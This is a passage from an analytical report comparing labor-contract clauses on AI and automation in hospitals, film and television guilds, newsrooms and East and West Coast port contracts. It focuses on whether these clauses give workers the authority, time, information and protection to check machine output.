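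AI language may also have been fairly easy for hospitals to concede. Four safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured patients, settled while richer ones were still heading for the strike. NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* lists among the terms "model AI language" intended to ensure that patients always have a real nurse at the bedside. If the wording does that, it is closer to a staffing rule than to a right to override AI, since it keeps a nurse in the room without specifying what the nurse may do about the software.

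The contract at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh connects AI to staffing more directly. About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners ratified the three-year contract on October 26, 2026, eleven days after 99 percent of those voting authorized a strike. It includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and clinical judgment (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). A staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse cares for. If the agreement stops the hospital from using AI to justify raising that number, nurses keep time they could use to check the AI's work.

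Checking is extra work, however, and a staffing ratio set before the software was introduced doesn't include time for it. The contract also raises staffing levels across the hospital's units, but the union said this was needed because of a growing number of older and sicker patients, so much of the added time may go to them.

### Reviewing the system before the hospital relies on it

Mount Sinai's nurses, who struck alongside Montefiore's, got a different kind of clause. A union fact sheet that Gothamist saw says that AI will support nurses and that the hospital will notify the union before it introduces technology that affects their practice. St. Charles has to give notice of new technology and also discuss it with the union. A duty to discuss is still weaker than a duty to bargain, because the employer can hold the discussion and then go ahead as planned.

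The contract at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital, on Long Island, goes further. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, writes that it lets nurses review AI technology before the hospital implements it, which she calls a first for nurses' contracts in the state. At that stage, the hospital can still change its plans. Kane doesn't say whether the hospital must wait for the nurses' conclusions, or what happens if they advise against the system. Unless the contract requires the hospital to act on their objections, nurses can comment on a system but can't block it.

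Kane's article also shows why nurses might want to review a system early. She describes tools that time how long a nurse takes to dispense a drug, and says that companies selling electronic records systems are marketing AI that will go through charts before the end of a shift and question nurses' judgment. An override right may let a nurse disagree with a query about one chart, but it gives her no say over whether the hospital times her or has software audit her charts.

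The contract at Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn has an older, more general protection, which requires the hospital to consult nurses before fully introducing new technology. In an article addressed to Mehmet Oz, the head of the federal Medicare agency, NYSNA says the contract required Maimonides to start with a trial when it wanted to bring in an AI-powered thermometer. In the trial, the device gave 30 intensive-care patients the same temperature. Nurses checked with ordinary thermometers, found that several had high fevers, and were able to treat them.

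Here a contract term led fairly directly to nurses catching a dangerous fault. The account comes from Nancy Hagans, the union's president and a Maimonides nurse, who told it at a conference, so it is probably the best example the union had. But the mechanism is believable because the nurses had a second way of measuring the same thing, they expected to test the device, and the hospital didn't yet depend on it. One trial could also spare later nurses from having to notice the fault themselves, patient by patient.

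The fault was also very easy to spot. But a program that underestimates the risk of infection in one patient out of fifty would look normal to most nurses during a short trial. Finding that error would require a record of the program's predictions and the patients' outcomes, and someone with time to compare them. NYSNA says nurses in New York have won technology committees controlled by staff nurses, and that it is preparing them to evaluate AI. Such a committee could do the comparison if the hospital gave it the data.

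### Kaiser Permanente: the wording on human review

Kaiser Permanente's agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions is much longer than any of these clauses, but most of it concerns how Kaiser chooses and introduces technology. Kaiser is a health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics. It has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service workers. Since 1997 Kaiser and its unions have had a formal partnership, with joint committees on subjects that most American employers decide alone. They already had an agreement protecting workers against layoffs from technological change, so the AI negotiators spent little time on job losses.

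*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026), a study from the MIT Sloan School of Management, gives a detailed account of the talks by researchers who were in the room. They followed a subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives that met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time and more than 150 hours in total. Kaiser and the Alliance let the researchers watch on the condition that they not advise the negotiators, not comment before a settlement, and let both sides read a draft and suggest changes.

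The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and they acknowledge that some of their account of management's reasons is inference. Before the talks began, Thomas Kochan had presented his framework for involving workers in technology decisions to both sides, and he presented it again to the subgroup at their request. The unions later used it when drafting the agreement. The researchers were well placed to observe the talks, but they had contributed to the ideas whose adoption they were recording.

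One sentence in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) is the closest the agreement comes to a human-review clause. Under it, AI is meant to support the judgment of clinical and other staff, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Montefiore's clause specifies that an employee may act using her clinical judgment, but Kaiser's wording doesn't specify who evaluates, who may intervene, or who decides when intervention is appropriate. A Kaiser nurse who relied on it would have to show that it allows her, rather than a physician or manager, to intervene, and that doing so was appropriate.

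The vagueness came from a dispute over the word "override". According to Kochan and colleagues, managers repeatedly pointed out that the law already requires licensed clinicians to make the decisions and holds them accountable, implying that a license gave enough authority to overrule an algorithm. Union negotiators asked about their many members without professional licenses, whose experience may also give them good reason to depart from a recommendation. The two sides left "override" out of the final text and settled on language about complementing judgment, adding "professional practice" to include non-clinical staff.

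Management's point about licensing is true, but there is still a case for an override right. A license makes a nurse answerable to the state for her decisions, but it doesn't stop a hospital from disciplining her when she departs from the software. If she follows the software and harms a patient, the license makes it easier to hold her responsible. An explicit right to override the software would at least give her something to cite to her employer before a patient was harmed.

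### Kaiser Permanente: a say in the design

The negotiators argued most over when workers should become involved. Both sides supported "early involvement", but to the unions this meant helping to define the problem and consider solutions before Kaiser had chosen a product. Managers doubted that this was practical, citing confidentiality, the technical knowledge needed to assess products, and the fact that Kaiser's regions and units often make their own purchases. In some cases they thought workers could realistically join only when planning for implementation began, after the most important choices had been made.

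One manager objected to putting "inception" in the contract because it would be hard to define. He said ideas and pilot projects start in many places, and the unions might file grievances whenever they thought they had been involved too late. He was probably right, but those grievances would also have let the unions enforce early involvement. The final text gives them a much weaker basis for filing grievances. It promises to incorporate employee input into the life of a technology, which "may include" stages from identifying a problem to evaluating the result.

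Nobody in the talks had a list of the AI systems Kaiser was using. Union members asked for one several times, and managers replied that compiling it might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute this partly to decentralized purchasing and partly to the shortage of IT specialists in the subgroup. Few of the managers in the talks chose technology, and some union negotiators wondered who did. Workers can hardly be involved early in a purchase that their own managers don't know about, and they can't check a system's output if they don't know that AI produced it.

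The unions proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees. Managers objected that those committees handle confidential and financial matters, and both sides accepted that seats on them would not be enough to get workers involved earlier. They agreed instead on a national task force of five labor and five management members. It covers technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's markets (regional divisions) and can look at other large projects if its members agree.

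The text calls the task force "a working body, not think tank or discussion forum", but gives its members no power to approve, delay or stop a system. They will hear about and discuss planned systems, recommend ways to develop and use them, and help sort out problems as Kaiser introduces the systems. They may suggest what training workers need, but other departments will write the training plans. Under the text, task force discussions do not replace any rights local unions have to notice and bargaining over the effects of new technology.

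This kind of influence could still improve oversight. A task force member who knew about Breslin's missing medication might recommend that Kaiser reject any hand-off tool that summarizes a chart without linking to the original orders. Kochan and colleagues suggest an interface that asks the worker to describe her own reasoning, which might reduce automation bias. Either change could help thousands of reviewers at once. But the task force does not review individual cases. When a summary omits a patient's drug during a night shift, the nurse on duty has to notice, and her power to act depends on her license, her local contract and the sentence about intervening "as appropriate".

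The agreement also relies on Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, each of which brings together frontline workers and managers from one department, often with doctors or dentists. The teams will get training in innovation, and Kaiser will improve the database that tracks their projects so that it can record technology ideas that don't yet have a sponsor. These teams already meet, and they know where a tool disrupts the work. But most of the wording is about generating and spreading new ideas, and the agreement sets up no separate procedure for a team to report that an existing system keeps making mistakes.

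The negotiators also did not settle how the teams and the national task force would pass ideas to each other. They considered using regional partnership councils, but found them overloaded and too different from one another. Kochan and colleagues think this gap is important because workers tend to stop offering ideas when nothing comes of them. They also warn that the teams will need time for the extra responsibility. Checking AI at the bedside will take time too, and the agreement sets aside no hours for either.

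### Which disputes stay local, and what has happened since

The agreement requires Kaiser to inform the union, following local practice, about any new AI technology for monitoring productivity or performance. If a union believes Kaiser failed to do so, it can use only the dispute procedure in its local contract, not the national one. A nurses' union in one region might therefore win a case about undisclosed monitoring that a union elsewhere, with weaker local language, would lose.

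This exclusion doesn't cover the sentence on human evaluation, but that sentence is in the preamble, which Kochan and colleagues conclude records shared values without setting clear, enforceable limits. The subgroup assembled the preamble mainly from union concerns that were left out of the task force and team proposals. Kochan and colleagues suggest that local contracts may focus more on such protections. A Kaiser worker who wants to know whether she can safely reject a recommendation would have to check her local contract.

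Similarly, a note in the negotiating copy of August 22, 2025, moves hiring, performance evaluation and discipline from the section on ethical use to the list of topics that the task force may discuss. The unions kept the right to raise the use of AI in those decisions, but got no rule about how Kaiser may use it.

Pay negotiations then nearly ended the AI agreement. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii, struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser ended national bargaining. It reached separate deals with the local unions in March, and the two sides attached the AI agreement to each local contract. Its survival suggests that both sides saw some value in it, or at least that neither found it much of a burden.

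Kaiser and the Alliance promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, a deadline that fell in the summer of 2026. The MIT study, published that July, still describes the launch as a future step, so its praise applies only to the plan. It recommends that management's members include the executives who choose technology, because few of them attended the talks. The two sides also agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership. That meeting may matter as much as the AI text, because the task force has no veto and depends on managers' willingness to listen.

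### The clauses side by side

The table shows whether each clause gives nurses the authority to act, time to check, information to judge by, and protection from discipline. For hospitals other than Kaiser, it relies on descriptions by unions and reporters, so "not mentioned" means the description omits the point. Just-cause rules and staffing standards elsewhere in a contract may fill some gaps.

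| Clause | Authority | Time | Information | Protection from discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United (a demand) | Override when clinically appropriate | Appropriate staffing, with no limit on alerts | Data and research behind recommendations | Explicit |
| Montefiore | Override of patient care decisions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | Own judgment when the nurse disagrees | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
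| Mount Sinai | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Notice to the union before rollout | Not mentioned |
| Northwell South Shore | Review before use, no stated power to refuse | Not mentioned | Early look at the system | Not mentioned |
| Maimonides | Consultation before full introduction | Trial period before full use | Results of the nurses' own tests | Not mentioned |
| Allegheny General | Protection of clinical judgment, details not given | Protection of staffing ratios | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
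| Kaiser Permanente | Ability to intervene "as appropriate" | None set aside | Task force hears of planned systems; unions get notice of monitoring tools | None in the AI agreement |

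## What film, television and newsroom contracts say

Unlike nurses, who bargained over software that advises them, screenwriters, actors and directors faced software that might replace them. Their unions therefore bargained mainly over who counts as the author, whose consent a studio needs and who gets paid. Their contracts lead to some human review, but mostly as a side effect. Some newsroom contracts explicitly require human review, because AI errors in news stories are presented to readers as fact.

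Most film and television writers, actors and directors are hired for one project at a time. Their unions negotiate minimum terms with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. For a writer, these include a minimum fee, rules on screen credit, and residuals, which are payments for later showings. A writer who creates an original story can also qualify for "separated rights", which include payments for sequels. If a studio could treat a chatbot's script as the first draft, the person who rewrote it might lose some of the fee, the credit and the rights.

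### Who counts as a writer

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI rules in September 2023. That year, the writers' and actors' strikes shut down the industry for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. The rules are in Article 72 of the writers' agreement, which *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces in part. Article 72 covers generative AI, which it describes as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content". WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that such a system is not a writer, so its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for what writers write.

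A company can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent, so either side can keep AI tools out of the writer's own work. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came wholly or partly from AI.

The current agreement runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030, and preserves all the 2023 protections, according to the summary by WGA (2026). Rules that the guild negotiated less than a year after ChatGPT's release will apply until 2030. The main addition is that a company must notify the guild in writing when it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI system, and must discuss the license, including any payment, if the guild asks. The contract text from WGA (2026) limits this duty to paid licenses to unaffiliated companies for systems open to the public, so a studio that trained a private model on its own scripts wouldn't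 have to notify the guild.

The guild can also call each company to a meeting at least twice a year to discuss its current and planned uses of AI. The guild can ask about the company's practices as a whole, but the meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so working writers may learn little from them.

Even the guild's practical advice is largely about pay. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* tells members to refuse AI transcription when they pitch an idea, on the grounds that a transcript is equivalent to making the writer leave written material behind for free. The guild does not base its objection on the mistakes a transcript could contain.

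### Rewriting an AI draft

A studio that hires a writer to revise an AI-generated screenplay has to tell her that AI wrote the draft, but it doesn't have to tell the audience. The Writers Guild seems to rely on members to report such cases, and WGA West asks anyone who has received AI-generated material to contact its research department. If a studio kept quiet, the writer might have no way of knowing, and a producer who doesn't realize that an outline came from a chatbot can't disclose it.

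An AI draft doesn't lower a writer's minimum fee. According to WGA East, a company can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay her a rewrite fee, because she counts as the first writer. The draft also doesn't count as source material for credits, and the company can't use it to deny her separated rights.

The 2026 agreement created a higher minimum for a "page-one" rewrite, in which a writer replaces all or substantially all of an existing screenplay. That minimum is $57,500 on a high-budget feature. Our writer might well replace every page, but the studio would owe her a first writer's fee instead of the page-one minimum.

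These rules remove much of what a studio could expect to save on the writer's fee by generating the draft. But they protect only the minimum fee, so if she usually earns far more, the studio could still offer her less than usual on the grounds that half the work is done. The rules also cover only AI text that nobody has previously published or exploited. A studio that first released an AI-written story online, then hired someone to adapt it, could argue that the story was source material like any novel. It's hard to say whether an arbitrator would agree.

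The studio can't make a writer prompt a chatbot, but it can give her a draft that a chatbot has written, and she has no contractual power to reject it. The law firm Akin Gump, in its guide *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, interprets the agreement as letting producers supply unpublished AI material and instruct writers to use it. The writer can turn down the job or argue that the draft is bad, as she could with a script by a person.

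These rules don't require her to check the draft either. She goes through every scene as she rewrites, so she may notice if the robbery copies a scene from an existing film, and she can propose a different one. But the studio decides what to film and could put the copied scene back.

### Actors and digital copies

The AI rules of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, center on consent. Its list of 2023 gains includes informed consent and pay for creating and using a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a particular performer. A producer also needs an actor's consent to prompt an AI system with her name and features if the generated face has eyes, ears, a nose or a mouth recognizable as hers.

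SAG-AFTRA members ratified a new four-year agreement in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, several of which close gaps in the consent rules. A copy of an actor that a producer makes from ordinary footage now explicitly gets the same protection as one made from a scan.

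Producers may still alter a performance digitally without asking the actor again, as long as they don't go beyond the way her work was scripted, performed or recorded. Under the new agreement, "scripted" refers to a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene, so a producer can't write a new line months later and treat it as part of what she agreed to.

For films and programs that start shooting from July 2027, a producer will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her into another language. The 2023 agreement allowed this without consent. But the actor consents to the use of her voice and face before the dub exists, and she won't necessarily check the result. If she speaks no Korean, for example, she can't judge a Korean translation, so somebody else has to.

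The agreement has a different rule for "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not recognizable as any particular actor. The best-known is Tilly Norwood. Before the talks, many expected the union to demand that producers pay into a fund whatever a human actor would have earned in the role, an idea nicknamed the "Tilly Tax". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources said this was a nonstarter because synthetics were still hypothetical for the studios.

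Producers agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must first notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic adds something a digital replica of a real actor could not. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what an actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will deter companies.

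This is the guild term closest to Ben Green's proposal that an institution should justify an algorithm before using it. It's still well short of a veto, since a studio willing to risk damages could probably go ahead. The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value", and the value is to the film, so a producer could meet the test with a spectacular stunt. The definition of a synthetic also excludes any character voiced by a real person, so a producer might avoid the process by hiring a voice actor.

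### Directors and AI footage

The Directors Guild of America (DGA) has rules that come closer to human review. Its 2023 terms barred studios from delegating members' work to generative AI. In June 2026, the guild announced a new agreement that it said renewed those terms and reaffirmed that members' work must be "performed by a person" (DGA, 2026). Members voted overwhelmingly to ratify the agreement. These terms are a kind of staffing rule, but they reserve a whole creative job for people instead of requiring a person to attend a machine.

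The new terms also give directors control over AI-generated footage. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a guide for television directors, sums up the principle as "footage is footage", meaning that the director does the same job whether a camera or a computer produces the images. The studio must consult the director before using generative AI on a picture's creative elements. TheWrap reports that studios must also tell directors during hiring negotiations whether and how a project will use AI, so a director who objects can turn the job down.

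If a studio wants AI to generate the crowd for a stadium scene, for example, the director should be able to ask for changes, as she could ask for another take. Someone with authority over the scene would then look closely at the AI's output. But the studio can consult her without taking her advice, and most directors don't control the final cut. She would also be judging whether the crowd suits the film. She might notice a face that closely resembled a real person's, but none of these rules requires her to check for one.

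The guide also includes a ban on retaliating against directors who assert their creative rights, a protection missing from the available descriptions of most hospital clauses. The ban probably protects a freelance director less than it would protect a nurse, because a studio can decline to hire her for its next picture and she would struggle to prove why.

Employers seem to read the three guild agreements in much the same way. *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026), a comparison by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, identifies common themes such as consent, notice, training licenses and the preservation of human creative work, but does not include checking AI output for mistakes.

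### Sign-off rules in newsrooms

Newsroom contracts have to deal with accuracy, and their wording varies. The NewsGuild clause calls for "editing and fact-checking by a human". The clause from the Writers Guild of America East, which represents screenwriters and journalists at some online publications, calls for an editorial employee to review AI material first. Politico's contract requires human oversight and compliance with the company's standards of journalistic ethics.

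"Editing and fact-checking" is the most demanding of these phrases, because an employer can't easily claim that a glance at the screen counts as either task. If the union suspected that nobody had checked an article, it could ask for the edit history and the fact-checker's notes. An employee who just opened the same article and clicked "approve" might arguably have reviewed it. "Oversight" is even looser, and could mean reading every article or supervising the system that produces them.

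The clauses also differ on who does the checking. "A human" could be a reporter, a manager or a freelancer who has never covered the subject. "An editorial employee" rules out sales staff and outside contractors, but not a manager who has to meet a traffic target. On the other hand, the Writers Guild East clause covers images as well as text. The NewsGuild clause doesn't cover images, though a fake photograph can mislead readers as badly as a false report.

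Both sign-off rules require the check before publication, which would be difficult for some products. A chatbot on a news site, for example, writes a new answer for each reader, so an editor can't read it first. Taken literally, the NewsGuild clause seems to rule out such a chatbot. A publisher might argue that a private answer to one reader isn't publication, and the wording is unclear on this point.

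A reference to ethics standards gives reviewers a test for the copy, whereas the other clauses only require them to look at it. Most newsrooms already have rules on sourcing and corrections, and an arbitrator could ask whether an AI summary met them. But these standards are usually the company's own, so management may be able to relax them for AI unless the contract prevents it.

Unions can also ask for labels on AI content. A label warns readers to be careful, but most of them can't check a court record or call the mayor's office. The writers' disclosure rule gives similar information to a professional who can act on it. A newsroom label would improve accuracy more if editors saw it too, because they could give AI copy a closer read.

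In a July 2026 count for Axios, Jon Schleuss put the number of NewsGuild contracts with AI provisions at 85 to 90. Some of these may have no sign-off rule, since CWA says its journalists are bargaining for job protections as well as journalistic standards. In other CWA contracts, workers on the podcast Snap Judgment won protection against the transfer of their work to AI models, and the video game company ZeniMax must use AI to support workers, not replace them. Neither term requires anyone to check what the AI produces.

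Schleuss's total also excludes the Writers Guild East's journalism contracts with AI terms. An older version of the guild's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions "strong protections against AI" in several online media contracts but doesn't give their wording.

### Doing the work or checking it

The writers' and directors' rules make a person responsible for the work, even when AI supplies some of the material. Under the actors' consent rules, an actor decides only whether a producer may use her likeness, and she isn't responsible for the AI output. The rule on synthetics requires the producer to justify choosing a machine. A newsroom sign-off rule allows AI to write the text but makes a person responsible for checking it. Some reporters can also withhold their names from AI rewrites, but that doesn't require anyone to check the rewrite.

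Someone who does the work is probably better placed to catch errors than someone who checks it. A screenwriter who starts from a blank page has to think about every line, while an editor reading fluent AI copy can easily lose focus. The difference shrinks when a studio gives the writer an AI draft and a short deadline. She is still the first writer under the contract, but her job may be much closer to the editor's.

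Pay also affects human review. A studio owes a first writer's fee for every AI draft it hires someone to rewrite, so each additional draft adds a fee. But a publisher pays a salaried editor the same whether she checks five or fifty AI articles a day.

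## What dockworker contracts say

The *Master Contract* between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and the employers' group USMX limits how many yard cranes one person may run at busy times. A newsroom sign-off rule, by contrast, lets the publisher decide how many AI articles one editor checks. The contract covers container work in East and Gulf Coast ports, from Maine to Texas, from October 2024 to September 2030. Article XI, on new technology and "workforce protection", contains most of its rules on machines. Most of these are staffing rules, but a few affect how well a person can supervise a machine.

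### What the East and Gulf Coast contract bans

Until the contract expires, employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated equipment to handle containers. The contract defines "fully automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". An employer would break the rule by running a crane all night with nobody involved, but if a worker started the crane each evening and freed it when it got stuck, the employer could argue that this was human interaction. Ben Green's objection to laws against "solely" automated decisions applies here too.

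The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. This ban is harder to avoid because it applies even when a person controls every movement from an office. Article XI doesn't give a reason. An operator on the crane can look directly at the people below, which may well be safer than watching them on a screen, but the ban also keeps the job on the dock.

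### How an employer introduces new equipment

Employers can still introduce other technology, but they have to complete a set procedure before they buy it. For example, an employer that wants software to help crane operators place containers must first write to the affected local unions and the two heads of a joint New Technology Committee, which has three members from each side. The contract includes a model letter in which the employer explains the effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, proposes staffing levels, and describes how each group's work will change. The employer also promises training and certifies that it hasn't bought anything yet.

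The terminal and the local unions then have 120 days to negotiate. If they reach an agreement, the committee's heads have up to 30 days to review it. If there is no agreement, the committee has 30 days to settle the open issues, and any it can't settle go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator must issue a binding ruling within 30 days of the end of the arbitration. If every step took the full time allowed, a dispute would reach the arbitrator about six months after the letter, or later if both sides agreed to extensions. A minor change that doesn't affect jobs, staffing or hours can skip this process if both heads of the committee agree.

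The union can use this procedure to delay a system and bargain over it, but it doesn't have a clear veto. The employer may go ahead once the two sides agree on staffing and protections, or once the procedure is complete. An arbitrator could therefore approve a system on terms the union had rejected. It is less clear whether an arbitrator could block a system altogether.

Before the ratification vote, ILA executive vice president Dennis Daggett said that new technology would not reduce staffing or hours, according to Supply Chain Dive. Article XI contains no such general guarantee. It mentions reductions in staffing or hours only in the rule on minor changes, which can skip the procedure only if they cause no such reductions. The union could point to a general promise to protect the workforce, but an arbitrator would have to decide how much that promise requires.

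The trial may be the part of the procedure that helps oversight most. During the local talks, the employer can choose to demonstrate the technology for about 30 days to show that it works as the letter described. As with the thermometer trial at Maimonides, workers could find a fault before the employer depends on the system. A month should be long enough to notice a crane that keeps stopping for no reason, but probably not a sensor that misses a person on foot once a year.

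### Audits and the $10,000 penalty

Once a technology has completed the procedure, the ILA's international office can ask for an audit. The audit must start within 60 days unless both sides agree to a delay. The two sides jointly choose an outside auditor, who reports to the New Technology Committee within 30 days of finishing. If the auditor finds that a terminal has introduced technology in violation of Article XI, the terminal must pay $10,000 a day to the local container royalty fund, which pays extra wage benefits to dockworkers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the ILA may withhold labor.

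The audit is meant to check whether the technology performs as the employer promised. If a terminal had promised that an operator would control every lift onto a truck, the auditor could check whether cranes were making any of those lifts without one. If it had promised fewer collisions, the auditor could check that too. But the penalty is for breaking Article XI, not for having accidents, so a terminal with the agreed staffing and a poor safety record might owe nothing.

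A month of violations would cost the terminal $300,000, but the text doesn't specify whether penalties start accruing when the terminal first breaks the rules or when the committee notifies it. The terminal can dispute the audit through the grievance procedure.

That procedure should be much faster than the one at Politico, where journalists waited 15 months for a ruling. A local committee of three management and three union representatives must hear a grievance within 30 days. If it doesn't, and nobody has extended the deadline, the side that filed the grievance wins and the other side can't appeal. In urgent cases, either side can ask for an arbitrator after the leaders of the two sides have considered the matter. The arbitrator must hold a hearing within 24 hours, at the workplace if necessary. A crane operator who complained about a dangerous system could therefore get a ruling while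 the system was still new.

### Who controls a yard crane

Section 6 of Article XI of the USMX-ILA contract settles the dispute over yard cranes that stalled the talks in November 2024. It lets terminals add more of these cranes, on rails or rubber tires, and lets workers run them remotely. Staffing stays the same on rail-mounted cranes already in use. On new cranes, a union-represented operator must have control of the cargo's vertical and horizontal movement when the crane is serving a ship or a truck.

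Software may help the operator within the stacks, but the contract is vague about how much. The contract's term for the software, "Operator Assisted Technology", suggests that a person still runs each move. But an appendix on human operation cites ports where automation handles repetitive motions and people control the complex tasks. An employer could argue that rearranging a stack overnight is repetitive work. If the two sides can't agree on the software, they use the same procedure as for other new technology, which includes arbitration.

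The appendix also describes how containers in a dense stack, which may be only two inches apart, can block the operator's direct view. Its suggested remedies are cameras, monitors and augmented reality, which adds information to the picture on her screen. Other aids include sensors that track the load's position, systems that detect obstacles, and controls that stop the load from swaying. According to the appendix, these tools make human operators about as precise as automation, but it doesn't cite any tests.

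Employers and the union commit to researching and using such tools, but Section 6 doesn't require any particular camera or screen. An operator in an office may therefore know only what the crane's own equipment shows her. If its obstacle detector misses a mechanic and no camera covers that spot, she will miss him too. Jeff Breslin, by contrast, could look through a patient's notes when a summary seemed wrong.

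An operator who controls the load directly should be able to stop it when she sees a problem. But Section 6 doesn't mention an emergency stop or specify whether she can interrupt a move the software is making inside a stack. A union that wanted to improve oversight could ask for both in the local talks.

The terminal must have at least one operator per crane when it is working a ship and handling trucks at the gate at the same time. When it is working only a ship, the local parties negotiate the number of operators, and the ILA and USMX must approve it. Section 6 sets no minimum for times when only trucks are arriving or when the cranes are only tidying the stacks. Under a local agreement, the same operator might therefore run one crane on a busy afternoon and several at night.

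This is a staffing rule, but it probably improves oversight more than most because it limits how much one person has to watch. An operator running four cranes may be looking at another screen when something goes wrong, but with only one crane she can follow a container down to the truck. On truck and ship lifts she also does the work herself, as a screenwriter does, rather than approving what a machine has done. That doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because she may make mistakes that the software wouldn't.

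### Checking every truck at the gate

Article VIII of the contract, which covers clerks, comes closer to a sign-off rule. Each time a truck enters or leaves, a union clerk must visually confirm that the details match those in the appointment system. She must do this in real time and "not from a recording", which seems to allow a live video feed. If the truck is carrying a different container from the one listed, she can tell from the number painted on it. This gives her an independent way to check the system, as ordinary thermometers do for the Maimonides nurses.

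The rule doesn't limit how many lanes one clerk may watch or specify whether she can hold a truck when the details don't match. A clerk with a long line of trucks and a manager urging her to keep it moving could easily become a reviewer in name only.

Article VIII also bars employers from using automation, AI or quantum computing to perform clerical functions. Yet the same paragraph lists technologies that employers must bring to the New Technology Committee, including optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads container numbers from camera images. That requirement would make little sense if the contract banned all such software. The two sides may have meant to let cameras help clerks but not replace them, and an arbitrator might have to decide whether a particular use does one or the other.

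Some senior clerks also get read-only access to the terminal's main computer system. They can see who changed a record, and they can review major software updates with management before the updates take effect. The stated purpose of their access is to show the union who is doing clerks' work and to find cases where someone else has taken it over, though these clerks would also be well placed to spot a program that keeps sending containers to the wrong row.

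### A real review procedure, for damaged containers

The contract's most complete review procedure, in Article IX, covers the physical inspection of containers, not AI. ILA maintenance workers inspect containers against a detailed list of major damage. The list includes cuts longer than 19 inches in a side panel and holes at least nine inches square in the floor, but not ordinary dents. A worker who finds major damage can record it on a form and mark the container as out of service.

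The shipping line then has to repair the container or disagree. If it disagrees, it can put the container back into service or move it empty to another place. The union has a right to know what the line did and can file a grievance. If the grievance procedure finds that the line should have repaired the container, the line owes $1,000, or $2,000 if the violation was willful. An independent auditor can examine the line's records.

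This procedure gives the reviewer a standard to apply and a record of her objection, and it allows for the possibility that she is wrong. ILA members do the repairs, so they have some reason to find damage, while the shipping line has a reason to avoid the expense. Letting the line disagree, but making it pay if it was wrong, gives both some reason to judge the damage accurately. The AI clauses in the hospital contracts include no comparable way to decide afterwards whether the nurse or the software was right, although a grievance over a particular override might raise the question.

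The procedure also has a weakness, because the shipping line can send the container out before the dispute is settled. A later payment wouldn't help a worker the container had already injured. The contract is stricter about chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks carry containers. A chassis with major damage may not leave the terminal with a container until someone repairs it.

### Automation on the West Coast

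Dockworkers in California, Oregon and Washington made a different bargain. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), agreed to let employers automate terminals from 2008 in return for substantial benefits, according to a March 2025 factsheet by the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which represents the employers. According to a description that PMA (2019) quoted in a letter to Los Angeles harbor officials, the union gained maintenance and repair work in exchange, including work on the new automated equipment.

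These accounts come from employers, but the current contract supports them. In ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document*, which runs from 2022 to 2028, both sides recognize that robotics and other technologies will "replace a certain number of equipment operators". The union gets the repair work but may not interfere with labor-saving devices, and employers don't have to hire "unnecessary men".

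West Coast employers can also introduce technology much sooner than employers on the East Coast. ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Clerks' Contract Document* (2023) reproduces a 2002 framework for technology that affects clerks, and the current longshore contract still relies on it. After a local discussion, the employer sends the union a letter describing the system and may start using the system 35 days later. The two sides exchange replies and negotiate during that time, but arbitration can continue after the system is running. On the East Coast, the arbitrator rules before the employer buys the equipment, so the employer has less to lose by changing its plans.

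West Coast employers may in practice need more cooperation than the contract requires. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, the common view is that a terminal that wants to automate has to approach the port commission together with the union, according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). Long Beach Container Terminal got the union's approval for a project it finished in 2021. In Tacoma, the ILWU local opposed Husky Terminal's 2026 request to the publicly owned port, saying that automated AI equipment would replace dozens of workers, according to The Stand's *Longshoremen fight back against job-killing automation* (2026). SupplyChainBrain's *The Issues Already Shaping 2028's West Coast Port Labor Talks* reports that the last round of bargaining largely kept the existing framework and left many of the most contentious questions to be settled case by case.

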